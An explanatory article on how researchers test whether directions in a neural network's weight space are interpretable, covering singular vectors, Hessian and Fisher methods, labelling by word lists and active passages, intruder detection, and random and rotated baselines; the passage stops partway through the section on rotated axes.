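# How to test whether a direction in a neural network's parameter space is interpretable

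## What a parameter-space direction is, and what calling it interpretable claims

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Most of that research studies the signals that pass through the network, but a smaller part studies the weights themselves. A typical finding about the weights has the form "this direction in the space of the weights does such-and-such". "Direction" has an exact meaning here, although researchers compute directions in several quite different ways. They usually go on to call the direction "interpretable", a loose term that people use for at least five separate claims.

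### The parameter vector and moves within it

A network's parameter vector θ is a list of all its weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for a network's mechanisms in the space of these vectors because training works by changing θ. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, so its θ is one point in a space of 67 million dimensions.

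A parameter-space direction is a unit vector d with one entry for each weight in the network. It specifies fixed proportions in which to change all the weights together, though many of the entries may be zero. Moving a distance α along d turns a network with weights θ into one with weights θ + αd. Running the same text through both networks and comparing the outputs measures the direction's effect for that text and that α.

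In practice, the weights are grouped into matrices, and each matrix W turns an incoming vector x into an outgoing vector Wx. A direction can change just one of these matrices. The simplest such direction is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th entry of u and the j-th entry of v. If u and v have unit length, then uvᵀ flattened into a vector does too, so it counts as a direction.

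Ablation removes a direction's contribution and is a special case of moving θ along d. The amount of θ that lies along d is the dot product θ·d. Full ablation subtracts that much of d from θ, and partial ablation subtracts less.

### Weight directions and activation directions

An activation is the vector of intermediate numbers that a network computes at some layer for a given input. Activations change with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. Much of the field works with directions in activation space. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature, some property of the input, as a direction that the network adds to its activations in proportion to how strongly the property is present.

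A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how a weight direction differs. Take

W = 3·u₁v₁ᵀ + 1·u₂v₂ᵀ,

with v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). Feed in x = (2, 0). Its overlap with v₁ (the dot product) is 2, so the first term contributes 3 × 2 × u₁ = (3.6, 4.8). Now feed in x = (0, 5). The overlap with v₁ is zero and the first term contributes nothing, although it has three times the strength of the second. Deleting it would leave the output exactly as it was. For x = (−2, 0) the overlap is negative, and the term pushes the output the opposite way along u₁.

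v₁ and u₁ are both activation directions, v₁ in the matrix's input space and u₁ in its output space. The weight direction pairs them, adding u₁ to the output in proportion to the input's component along v₁. The usual shorthand is that the component reads along v and writes along u.

The zero in this example is the main reason to hope that a network's weights can be decomposed into parts. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weights which read from a subspace orthogonal to the current activations have no effect downstream. Braun and colleagues contend that if a single mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, one vector in parameter space implements that mechanism, even if it involves neurons spread across many layers. A change along that vector changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, and ablating it should make no difference on any other input.

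### Where candidate directions come from

A network's mechanisms do not generally correspond to individual neurons, attention heads or layers, so researchers compute candidate directions instead. Every such calculation optimises some quantity.

The oldest tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix W as a sum σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. *six and a half intuitions for svd* explains the compact form, W = UΣVᵀ. The u's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, as are the v's, and the singular values σ are positive strengths in descending order. Each term is a singular component, and the small matrix above is already in this form. The amount of W that lies along uvᵀ is σ, so ablating a singular component means subtracting σuvᵀ. The unit input that W stretches most is v₁, the one it stretches most among those at right angles to v₁ is v₂, and so on. The sum of the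 first k terms is the rank-k matrix closest to W in squared error.

This calculation uses only the matrix, with no text and no other layer, so it takes little compute. But σ therefore measures how strongly a component would act on an input that overlapped v, not whether such inputs ever occur. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of transformers, the architecture of today's language models, with those of random matrices, and reports clear differences among the smallest values as well as the largest. Wherever these differences occur, the singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the activations, so a low σ is a poor reason to dismiss a component.

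The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L, the quantity that training reduces, with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Haink (2023), in *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, uses the standard approximation that the loss near a minimum is quadratic, with curvature given by H. Moving a distance α from the minimum along d then raises the loss by ½α²dᵀHd. If d is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the increase is ½α²λ, and moving along two different eigenvectors raises the loss by the sum of their separate increases. The leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss rises fastest.

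That loss is an average over a whole data set, so moving the weights along a direction that matters a great deal to one text in a hundred thousand barely changes it. This makes the loss a poor guide for anyone trying to name directions. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that an eigenvalue can be large partly because its direction is associated with high-variance inputs. Memory also limits how many directions can be computed. The paper's network has 410,880 weights, which is small by current standards, but its full Hessian would need memory in the terabyte range, so the experiment computes only the 5,000 largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors.

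The Fisher matrix concerns the network's outputs instead of its loss. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the usual measure of how far one such distribution q lies from another, p, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ), summed over the possible outputs y.

The KL divergence from p to q is zero when the two agree and grows when q gives little probability to what p makes likely. If p puts 0.9 on "Paris" and 0.1 on "London" while q puts 0.5 on each, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. For a single input x, the Fisher matrix is F(x) = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ], where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The average is over the model's own output probabilities, so computing F(x) doesn't require correct answers. For a small move αd, the KL divergence between the outputs before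 and after the move is about ½α²dᵀF(x)d.

One can sum these matrices over all the observations and take the eigenvectors of the total, as *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) does for the parameters of fitted formulas. The sum has the same drawback as the averaged Hessian. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) keep the examples separate and look for a shared set of vectors hⱼ. They approximate each example's Fisher matrix as a sum of terms hⱼhⱼᵀ with non-negative weights, minimising the squared error. If a vector has a large weight on a group of examples, the model's predictions on that group are sensitive to parameter changes in that direction.

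*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) presents L3D, a method that works from the gradients of individual samples. L3D takes the network's output on one input and measures its divergence from a reference, which is the output on a second input drawn at random. It then computes the gradient of that divergence with respect to the weights, which is the change in the weights that would increase the divergence fastest. From many such pairs, L3D learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, only a few of which are needed to rebuild any one gradient. In the experiments, it uses only the largest tenth of the coefficients in each batch and minimises the remaining error as a fraction of the gradient's length. A gradient is as easy to rebuild from −d as from a direction d, so the sign of a direction has no meaning.

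Random references are noisy, but Chrisman and colleagues preferred them because a uniform output would favour directions that affect unusually high or low values, and the average output may not resemble anything the network produces. They say all three seemed to work in early prototypes, though they did not test this rigorously.

The L3D paper tests its method on one attention block of an eight-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, using 100 directions, with a reconstruction error of 40%. One direction mattered most for texts ending in "Once upon", where it strongly affected the score of "a". Another did the same for "Thank" and "you". The main text shows ten directions that the paper calls cherry-picked. An appendix gives the full set and leaves readers to annotate them, though the paper describes most as readable. The directions come from a definite optimisation, but the evidence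 that they mean something is an impression that readers can check by eye.

The remaining family of methods splits the weights into learned pieces. Braun and colleagues train a set of vectors in parameter space so that they sum to θ (faithfulness), few of them suffice to reproduce the output on any one input (minimality), and each spans as few ranks and layers as possible (simplicity). Each vector is as large as the network, so the method uses a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues apply that approach to their 67-million-parameter model, with a stricter requirement on which pieces one can ablate together. They compare the result to an SVD with more terms than the matrix's rank, in which each term groups weights with similar downstream effects.

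These objectives use squared error, curvature, change in output, rebuilt gradients and the number of pieces in use, none of which depends on what a person could name. In the last family, "simplicity" means low rank, but a rank-one matrix can still read from and write to an obscure mixture of things. Braun and colleagues argue that pieces with their three properties would deserve to be called the network's mechanisms. That may be right, but it is a claim about the network, and people may have no word for a given mechanism. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues hesitate to define features as human-understandable concepts because a protein-folding model might discover a useful chemical structure that nobody yet understands.

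### Five claims in one word

In an invented example, a researcher takes the SVD of a weight matrix from a middle layer of a language model, inspects one singular component σuvᵀ and labels it "names of cities". Calling this component interpretable could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it predicts for "names of cities" | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| People can label it | Readers who see what the component reads and writes, but not the label, say "cities", and find no such theme in random material | Labelling, with baselines |
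| The network uses it | Subtracting σuvᵀ changes the predictions on texts about Lagos or Osaka | Ablation; joint ablation, in case another component fills the gap |
| Its effect stays within the label | The same subtraction leaves recipes and computer code almost untouched | Specificity; joint ablation |
| It is a better unit than the alternatives | Neurons, random directions and blends of neighbouring components give less clean results in the same tests | Baselines; networks with known mechanisms |
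| It would turn up again | A second network, trained from a different random start, has a closely matching component that earns the same label | Stability |

The first claim can hold without the second, as the two-by-two matrix shows. If the city component's v has no overlap with any activation that real text produces, the component does nothing, even if a reader finds many city names in u. The second claim can also easily hold without the first. A leading Hessian eigenvector is important to the loss by construction, but that gives no reason to think a short phrase describes it.

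A component can also pass the first two tests and fail the third. For example, ablating it might ruin predictions about Lagos because it ruins all predictions. "Names of cities" would then accurately describe some of what the component does but be misleading as a description of the whole. Chrisman and colleagues raise a related worry about circuits that act as "scaffolding" for every output, which a method that rewards sparse use may not accommodate properly.

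The comparative claim, that one method's components are more interpretable than another's, is easy to overlook. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* describes the weight matrices in one type of layer as having a natural decomposition into "orthogonal, interpretable rank-1 subspaces", each pairing a detector of input patterns with an effect on the output. Every matrix, even one of random numbers, can be decomposed into orthogonal rank-one pieces, so that part of the description follows from algebra alone. The claims that need evidence are that these pieces are interpretable and that they are more interpretable than the pieces another method would produce.

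Research papers often combine several of the claims. In the abstract of *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) describe the components of parameter decomposition as interpretable and faithful to the network's operations, the circuits they recover as reproducible, and their edits as having negligible side effects on other inputs. These are four of the five claims, and each needs its own experiment. Matena and Raffel define a "processing strategy" as a part of the model that is important for processing a group of examples, typically a group with an interpretable theme. This definition combines the first two claims, but their experiments test them separately. People judge whether a component's top examples share a theme. Matena and Raffel also perturb the model along the component's direction to test whether predictions on those examples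 change more than predictions on random ones.

They also repeat the decomposition from five random seeds, which bears on the last claim. The seeds change the starting point of the decomposition but not the network, so agreement between runs shows that the search is reliable, which is weaker than showing that a second network would contain the same thing. Repeating an SVD doesn't provide even that weaker evidence, because the calculation has no random start and always returns the same components from the same matrix, up to a flip of sign, unless two singular values are equal. It also isn't enough for a group of directions to persist, because a label belongs to one direction. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) notes that the space spanned by the leading Hessian eigenvectors stays fairly stable during training,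 while the individual eigenvectors can rotate within it or swap places.

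## How directions get their labels, and how labels mislead

The SVD returns a component as two vectors, u and v, and a strength σ, but no label such as "names of cities". Researchers produce a label either by converting the vectors into words or by collecting text on which the component is active, and each method misses something the other would show.

### From a vector to a phrase

One can convert a vector into words using only the model's weights. At each position in a text, a transformer passes a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, turns the stream into a score for each token. Apart from a normalisation step, a token's score is the dot product of its row with the stream. A vector u that a component adds to the stream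 has as many entries as each row, so one can take the same dot products with u alone.

Suppose the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8) and the rows for four tokens are (1, 2) for "fire", (2, 1) for "flame", (2, −1) for "table" and (−2, −1) for "ice". Their dot products with u are 2.2, 2.0, 0.4 and −2.0. The labeller sorts the tokens by dot product, sees "fire" and "flame" at the top, and labels the direction "fire". Real lists are made the same way, but GPT-2, an early family of language models from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the labeller looks at the top ten or twenty.

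These products show which tokens' scores would rise if the network added u to the stream just before the end. A component in one of the last layers does nearly that. A component in an early layer writes output that later layers use, and its u may not correspond to any words. An unreadable list of tokens is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing.

The alternative is to run the network over a large body of text, record how active the component is at every position, and name what the most active passages have in common. Bushnaq and colleagues use two definitions of "active". The first is ‖u‖(v·x), the overlap between the incoming activation x and the vector v, scaled by the length of u. The second is causal importance. The two can differ because a subcomponent may respond strongly to its input while later computation suppresses the effect.

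The two routes can also give one component different labels that are both correct. For example, a component might activate on phrases like "the mayor of" and make city names more likely to come next. Projecting u gives the label "names of cities", while the passages where the component is active give "phrases that introduce a city". A researcher who tests the first label by looking for activity on the word "Lagos" would wrongly conclude that the label is false.

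### Labelling GPT-2 medium by hand and by machine

In 2022, Millidge and Black projected the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium's weight matrices into words. Recent work on weights, such as *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026), still cites their study. The model has 24 blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Millidge and Black took the SVD of the MLP matrices and of each attention head's output-value (OV) matrix, which determines what the head copies from one position to another. One head in block 22 had separate singular vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and journals, and social media. They considered 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks highly interpretable.

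They also counted how many directions fitted a single theme, by reading the word lists of 40 singular vectors from the input matrix of every MLP layer, 960 directions in all. A direction passed if about 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, a threshold they described as subjective. They rejected directions with two clear themes and tended to reject doubtful ones. Reading the lists took about six hours, or roughly 22 seconds per direction, and was done by the same people who proposed the method.

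The share that passed rose with depth in the network and formed an inverted U when plotted against singular rank. The first singular vector mostly picked out very common or very rare tokens, and the next few dozen gave the clearest themes before the themes faded. Brown, who had applied the SVD to image networks, also reported that the first direction was an exception. In one ImageNet model, it tended to encode a fur or hair texture shared by many classes.

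Reading lists by hand takes too long for large models. Millidge and Black estimated that it would take 330 hours for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the family, so they gave the lists to GPT-3. Their prompt presented the task as a verbal aptitude test and included worked examples, some with a theme and others with a statement that the words had nothing in common. GPT-3 made up themes for lists that clearly had none when too many examples had themes, and labelled every list uninterpretable when too few did. An example about fire also led it to give fire as the theme of unrelated lists. Millidge and Black eventually used mostly negative examples and added a second prompt, a verifier, in which the model was given a list with its proposed theme and answered yes or no.

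The worked examples show how loosely a "correct" label could fit. One gives "prepositions" as the right answer for a list of five prepositions, five punctuation marks and five words like "the" and "is". In another, from the verifier's prompt, the approved verdict is "no shared meaning", though the list includes "balloon", "feather", "flying" and "Wings".

GPT-3 labelled the first 30 singular vectors of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. About 70 to 80% passed both prompts, and this share stayed roughly flat from the first vector to the thirtieth. In the hand labels, the first vector had failed and the later ones had become less interpretable, and Millidge and Black called the difference a major inconsistency. The "prepositions" example in the prompt may explain part of it, because the first singular vector usually produces that kind of list, so the example led GPT-3 to pass lists that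 the human labellers had failed. There were no correct labels to check either set against. Millidge and Black sometimes preferred GPT-3's reading to their own, but they suspected that it was biased towards finding themes, which the verifier only partly corrected.

Millidge and Black's best evidence came from editing the model. In one head of block 22, they had labelled one singular vector "fire" and another "ice". They gave the model a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire" and subtracted σuvᵀ for one vector at a time. Removing the "fire" vector lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than removing other vectors did, and removing the "ice" vector raised it. The labels predicted which edit would matter and whether it would raise or lower the log-probability, which no word list can show. But this example covers only one word in one head, and they also found that removing a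 single vector was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour. They suspected that many layers do similar processing at once.

One critic pointed out that readable axes are much older than transformers. Latent semantic analysis, a technique from information retrieval, counts how often each word occurs in each document and takes the SVD of the resulting table. The axes are often readable, at least after a further rotation, even though no neural network is involved. The critic was unsure whether this means that readable axes are no sign of semantic processing, or that much of what people call semantic processing is simple word association. Either way, a readable axis is weak evidence that the network computes with that axis in particular. Related words tend to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, so a vector that happens to point towards "lawsuit" will probably have "litigation"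 among its top words as well. Comparisons with random matrices can show how often this happens by chance.

Other critics noted that an SVD cannot return more directions than the rank of the matrix, but a network may use many more, so a singular vector could be an average of several of the network's directions. Millidge and Black accepted this. They also conceded that the network might actually compute along mixtures of singular vectors, and that their method could not rule this out. When asked what would happen if they removed every readable direction, or every unreadable one, they said they had not tried it and expected it to damage the network too much to be informative. They did not accept the objection that singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are unstable, replying that the values in their matrices were reasonably well spaced.

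### Singular vectors in more recent work

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, observe that several studies had inferred features from the singular vectors of attention matrices without a sound justification. They set out to explain when and why singular vectors should align with features.

Xue and Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* revisits the MLP layers of GPT-2 and measures how much each singular component contributes directly to a prediction. This helps researchers choose which components to label, but a large contribution doesn't confirm the label. A component labelled "cities" might contribute to a prediction of "Lagos" because it promotes capitalised words.

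The most thorough checks on singular-vector labels come from work on CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to place matching pictures and captions close together in a shared space. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) take the SVD of the OV matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP image network. Because the space is shared, they can compare the vector that a component writes with the embedding of any phrase. They take their phrases from a large dictionary of everyday concepts instead of using tokens.

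Gentile and colleagues argue that listing the nearest concepts is misleading. If the dictionary has "red" and "apple" but not "red apple", a vector for red apples will be labelled as one or the other. Their method rebuilds the vector as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights. It starts with the closest concept, then repeatedly adds one that matches whatever is still unexplained. An extra term favours concepts similar to those already chosen, so that the list reads as one idea. For one vector, the method returns "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". A reader can sum these up as "pairs", which would not be clear from any one of the phrases alone.

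The cosine similarity between the rebuilt vector and the original also shows how much the label leaves out. Vectors rebuilt from lists of nearest concepts had low similarity to the originals, and longer lists barely helped. Without the extra term, the method rebuilt vectors well, but GPT-5-mini, which rated every list from 1 to 5 for coherence, rated its lists lower. The full method came close to the original vectors while keeping the lists coherent. The coherence ratings deserve less weight than the similarities, because the method selects for related concepts, which are also what GPT-5-mini rates highly. Some vectors could not be rebuilt well by any version, even with 50 concepts, perhaps because part of what they encode has no name.

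Gentile and colleagues then replaced the original vectors in the last layer with rebuilt ones, and the network classified images almost as accurately as before. They also retrieved the images closest to each vector and had a vision-language model grade how well those images fit the label.

Gentile and colleagues' strongest check used the labels to choose an edit. In a bird-classification test, many birds appear against backgrounds that don't match their natural habitat, which misleads the network. Removing the singular components whose labels concerned backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%, whereas removing the same number of components at random lowered it to 45.1%. This supports the background labels as a set, because wrong labels would have picked out the wrong components, but some individual labels could still be wrong.

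### How a label can be readable and wrong

A labeller who reads the fifteen most extreme tokens out of 50,000 sees 0.03% of the projection. Passages chosen for high activity are unrepresentative in the same way, because a component acts on every input that overlaps with v, and most overlaps are moderate. Bushnaq and colleagues, who label their subcomponents automatically, describe one with a label about mathematical notation in LaTeX, a typesetting language. That subcomponent is also slightly active outside such notation, on words like "Appendix", "proof" and "Newton".

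Sometimes the common theme is position in the text rather than the words themselves. Two of their subcomponents tend to be active on the tokens immediately after the first token of a sequence, whatever those tokens are. The automatic labels didn't include this pattern. A labeller looking for a common meaning will probably find one in any handful of passages, and position is easy to overlook.

Vague labels are hard to contradict. In the earlier blocks of GPT-2 medium, Millidge and Black often found "association clusters", such as words generally associated with news articles. They said that a reader can often recognize the theme even when it is hard to state. That may be true, but almost any noun could appear in a news article, so it is unclear what list of words would count against the label. *Beyond Components* (2025), by Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, divides a single attention head into directions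 with separate functions, including "entity salience" and "semantic separation". No text can contradict labels like these until there is a rule for which tokens count as salient or separated.

The sign of a singular vector can cause a subtler error. Since (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ, flipping both vectors leaves the component unchanged, and the software's choice of sign is arbitrary. The top and bottom of the projected list are therefore equally part of the component. In the earlier example, inputs with a positive overlap with v raise the score of "fire" and those with a negative overlap raise the score of "ice", so the label "promotes fire" is right for only half of the possible inputs.

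Millidge and Black found that the two ends of a direction usually represent different aspects of one broad topic, and sometimes opposites, such as fire and ice. But in some of their decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the overlap was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative. A labeller who reads only the positive end will miss the second computation, but reading both ends and reporting only the clearer one gives two chances to find a theme, so more labels will arise by chance.

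### Labels that predict when a direction matters

All of these errors come from fitting a phrase to evidence the labeller has already seen. One remedy is to turn the phrase into a rule and apply it to new text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, do this for single weights, which are the simplest parameter-space directions because each is a vector with one non-zero entry. Single weights in ordinary (dense) models are rarely promising candidates for interpretation, so they concentrate on weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces about 98 or 99% of the weights to zero.

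They first set one weight to zero and measure the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions at every position in a body of text. They collect the positions that account for 90% of the total divergence, with up to eight tokens of context on each side. A language model reads these passages and writes a rule for when the weight matters, as a short Python function with a one-line description. One rule is true when the current token is "import" or "from". They generate 100 candidate rules per weight and keep the best.

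To score a rule, they ablate the weight everywhere and measure how much the loss rises. They then restore the weight only where the rule is true, and call the fraction of the increase this removes the rule's *recovery*. If the increase falls from 0.0010 to 0.0002, the recovery is 1 − 0.0002/0.0010 = 0.8. The *inverse* is the same fraction when they restore the weight only where the rule is false. If 0.0009 of the increase remains, the inverse is 1 − 0.0009/0.0010 = 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.8, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75.

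If the effects at different positions added up, recovery and inverse would sum to 1 and the inverse would be redundant. The sums are close to 1 in the paper's examples, with 0.79 and 0.19 for one weight and 0.27 and 0.73 for another. So the inverse does little to exclude vague labels. A rule that is always true gets a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. The paper excludes such rules with a separate requirement that a rule be true at no more than half of all positions. With that cap, a rule that picks positions at random has an expected score of at most 0.5.

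Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wrote and chose the rules using one slice of text, then scored them on other slices. They evaluated a sparse model trained on Python code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text. The last column below counts only weights whose average score over ten new slices reliably met the threshold.

| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices |
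|---|---|---|---|
| Code, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

About one weight in eight in Pythia-70m seemed to have a clear label on the text used to write the rules, but almost none of those labels passed repeated testing. More than half of the sparse models' labels also failed, though a substantial group remained. Among the sparse weights with the largest effects on the loss, about a quarter passed the strictest test.

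The study's abstract gives 12 to 31% as the share of a sparse model's weights that have a single short description identifying their use, which matches none of these columns. Another abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the test on one new slice. The strictest column, at roughly 10 to 15%, is the appropriate measure of how many weights have a description that is reliable as well as short.

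The pass rate still depends heavily on which language model writes the rules. It differed by up to about 30 percentage points across four such models, with stronger models finding more rules that worked. The networks ranked in the same order under all four, so the comparison between sparse and dense networks looks solid, but the absolute pass rate partly reflects the labeller's ability, as it did with GPT-3.

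The rates also depend on what the rules can express. One weight in the code model helps prevent the model from closing a quotation too early. When the rules could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Once the rules could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the best one scored 0.83. A label can therefore fail because the rules cannot express the right description. These rules cannot express a semantic category like "refers to a person", so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat their figures as a lower bound.

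Testing labels weight by weight also showed details that broader labels miss. One neuron in the code model looks like a digit detector from its activations, but its nine non-zero input weights got separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that appears to detect speech verbs has some weights that respond to "said" and "whispered" and others that lower its activation on "thought" and "believed". The label "speech verbs" describes the neuron's strongest positive activations well but omits the second group.

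The same scoring procedure could be applied to a direction that involves many weights. For example, a researcher could ablate a singular component everywhere except where "names of cities" applies and compute the same two numbers. But even a perfect score would show only when the component matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that their rules don't describe what a weight computes once it is active.

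### Blind labelling and intruder detection

Many labels are too loose to write as a rule, so a judge has to decide whether they fit. Showing the judge the label first can bias that decision, because a judge who has read "cities" will look for cities. GPT-3's verifier was given the proposed theme before assessing it, and so was the model that graded images for Gentile and colleagues.

In blind labelling, the person checking a label doesn't know which label the component was given. In one version, a second labeller reads the same passages and writes a label independently, and a third person decides whether the two labels mean the same thing. In another, a judge matches evidence for ten components to a shuffled list of their ten labels. Random matching gets one right on average. This version penalises vague labels, since "words associated with news" could fit several of the ten components.

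Intruder detection doesn't need labels. A judge sees several passages on which a component is active and one on which it is not, and tries to pick the odd one out. The judge should succeed more often if the real passages have something in common. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a paper on splitting weights into components, describes a typical procedure with four real passages and one intruder. The intruder comes from another component that is active about equally often, so the judge can't identify it by rarity. Each passage is 41 tokens long and centred on a token where the component it came from is active. The judge does ten trials for each component, and the component's score is the fraction the judge gets right.

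Guessing gives a score of 0.2 on average. With ten trials, a guesser will reach 0.5 or more about 3% of the time, so six or seven of the 200 components the paper scores for each method would do so by luck. An average over all 200 is much more reliable than any one component's score.

A high score shows that the passages share something the judge can detect, but not what they share. The shared property could be as dull as punctuation, so a particular label needs its own test. *Weights Read and Write Features* adds that the score cannot detect redundancy, and that a decomposition could score well even if every component meant the same thing. That extreme case could not happen under the paper's own procedure, because the intruder would look like the other passages. But a decomposition with fifty near-copies of each of a few components could score well, since most intruders would come from a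 different group of copies. To check for redundancy, the paper also measures how much different components overlap in the tokens they are active on.

Bushnaq and colleagues use intruder detection to compare their subcomponents with transcoders, a standard tool for finding interpretable units in activations. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output with only a few of its many units active at once. They included both transcoders that replace one layer each and transcoders whose units write to several layers. They counted a subcomponent as active when its causal importance was above some threshold.

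When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored causal importances below 0.1, the subcomponents' scores improved drastically. With this cutoff, the subcomponents were competitive with transcoders trained to match each layer's activations, and more coherent than transcoders trained on the network's final output. The claim that weight components are about as interpretable as transcoder units therefore depends on ignoring the components' weakest activity.

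Bushnaq and colleagues defend the 0.1 cutoff by arguing that low values contribute little to performance. Keeping every subcomponent with a causal importance above zero gives a loss of 2.94, and keeping only those above 0.1 gives 2.95. This is a reasonable argument for treating the low values as noise on average, but it doesn't show that they are noise for every subcomponent. A label that fits the inputs where a subcomponent's causal importance is above 0.1 may still be wrong about the rest.

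## Comparison with random directions, neurons and untrained networks

If a judge finds the intruder in six of ten trials, or a list of fifteen tokens mostly fits one theme, that is good evidence that a direction is interpretable only if meaningless directions seldom do as well. To check this, researchers run the same test on a baseline, such as a random direction or a neuron, with the same labeller and threshold. A direction can beat a weak baseline for reasons unrelated to its label, so the choice of baseline matters. The table lists baselines roughly from weakest to strongest.

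| Baseline | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|
| A random vector in the space of all the weights | Any change to the weights would give the same result |
| A random rank-one matrix in the same layer, scaled to the same size | Any change of that size in that place would do |
| A random rotation of the top singular components | Only the subspace matters, and the axes within it are arbitrary |
| Neurons or single weights | The network's own units are just as readable |
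| The whole procedure, run on an untrained or shuffled network | The method, the labeller or the text produces the result without any learning |

### Random directions and the Gaussian control

In a space of n dimensions, a random unit vector has a cosine similarity of about 1/√n with any fixed vector. For the 67 million weights of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, that is about 0.0001. A random direction in the whole space changes every layer slightly and barely overlaps with any given direction, so nearly any direction that a researcher computes looks special by comparison. Comparing Hessian eigenvectors with random directions is also circular, because the eigenvectors are chosen for their effect on the loss.

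Comparing directions within one weight matrix W is fairer, but the two changes must also match in size. For random unit vectors u and v, ablation subtracts an amount uᵀWv, whose mean square is the sum of W's squared singular values divided by its number of entries. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, this amount is typically about a thirtieth of a typical singular value, so ablating a random direction does little damage mainly because it removes so little. A fair comparison subtracts σuvᵀ, where u and v are random and σ is the singular value of the component being tested. This adds a disturbance instead of removing part of W, but the two changes are equally large.

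A singular component still has an advantage over a random component of the same size, because the activations in a trained network vary mostly along a few directions, which a random v will largely miss. A singular vector that points along those directions will affect the output more than a random one, whatever its label. A stricter baseline also matches the typical size of v·x on real text.

Millidge and Black's control belongs near the weak end of the table because it amounts to projecting random vectors into tokens. They applied their method to random Gaussian matrices, whose singular vectors point in uniformly random directions, and saw no semantic structure in the resulting tokens. In GPT-2 medium, where the residual stream has 1,024 entries, a random vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with any one token's row of the unembedding matrix. If the 50,000 rows were independent, the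 best match among them would reach only about 0.13.

The control shows that similar rows in the unembedding matrix are not enough to turn an arbitrary vector into a themed list. However, a trained matrix may write mainly into a small part of the residual stream where related tokens lie close together, and perhaps most vectors in that part give themed lists. A Gaussian matrix can't test this. Millidge and Black also gave no pass rate for the control, either from their own reading or from GPT-3. GPT-3's pass rate would have been especially useful because GPT-3 had made up themes for meaningless lists.

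### Rotating the axes

A better control keeps the subspace and changes only the axes. Let W₅₀ = UΣVᵀ be the sum of the top 50 singular components, with 50 columns in each of U and V, and let r₁, …, r₅₀ be the columns of a random 50-by-50 rotation matrix. Then

W₅₀ = (Ur₁)(VΣr₁)ᵀ + (Ur₂)(VΣr₂)ᵀ + … + (Ur₅₀)(VΣr₅₀)ᵀ.

Each term is a rank-one matrix, and the terms still sum to W₅₀. The new writing vectors Urᵢ are orthogonal and span the same subspace as the old ones, but the reading vectors VΣrᵢ are no longer orthogonal unless the singular values are equal. A new writing vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with each old one, so if the old vectors had separate themes, its list of tokens should blend many of those themes.

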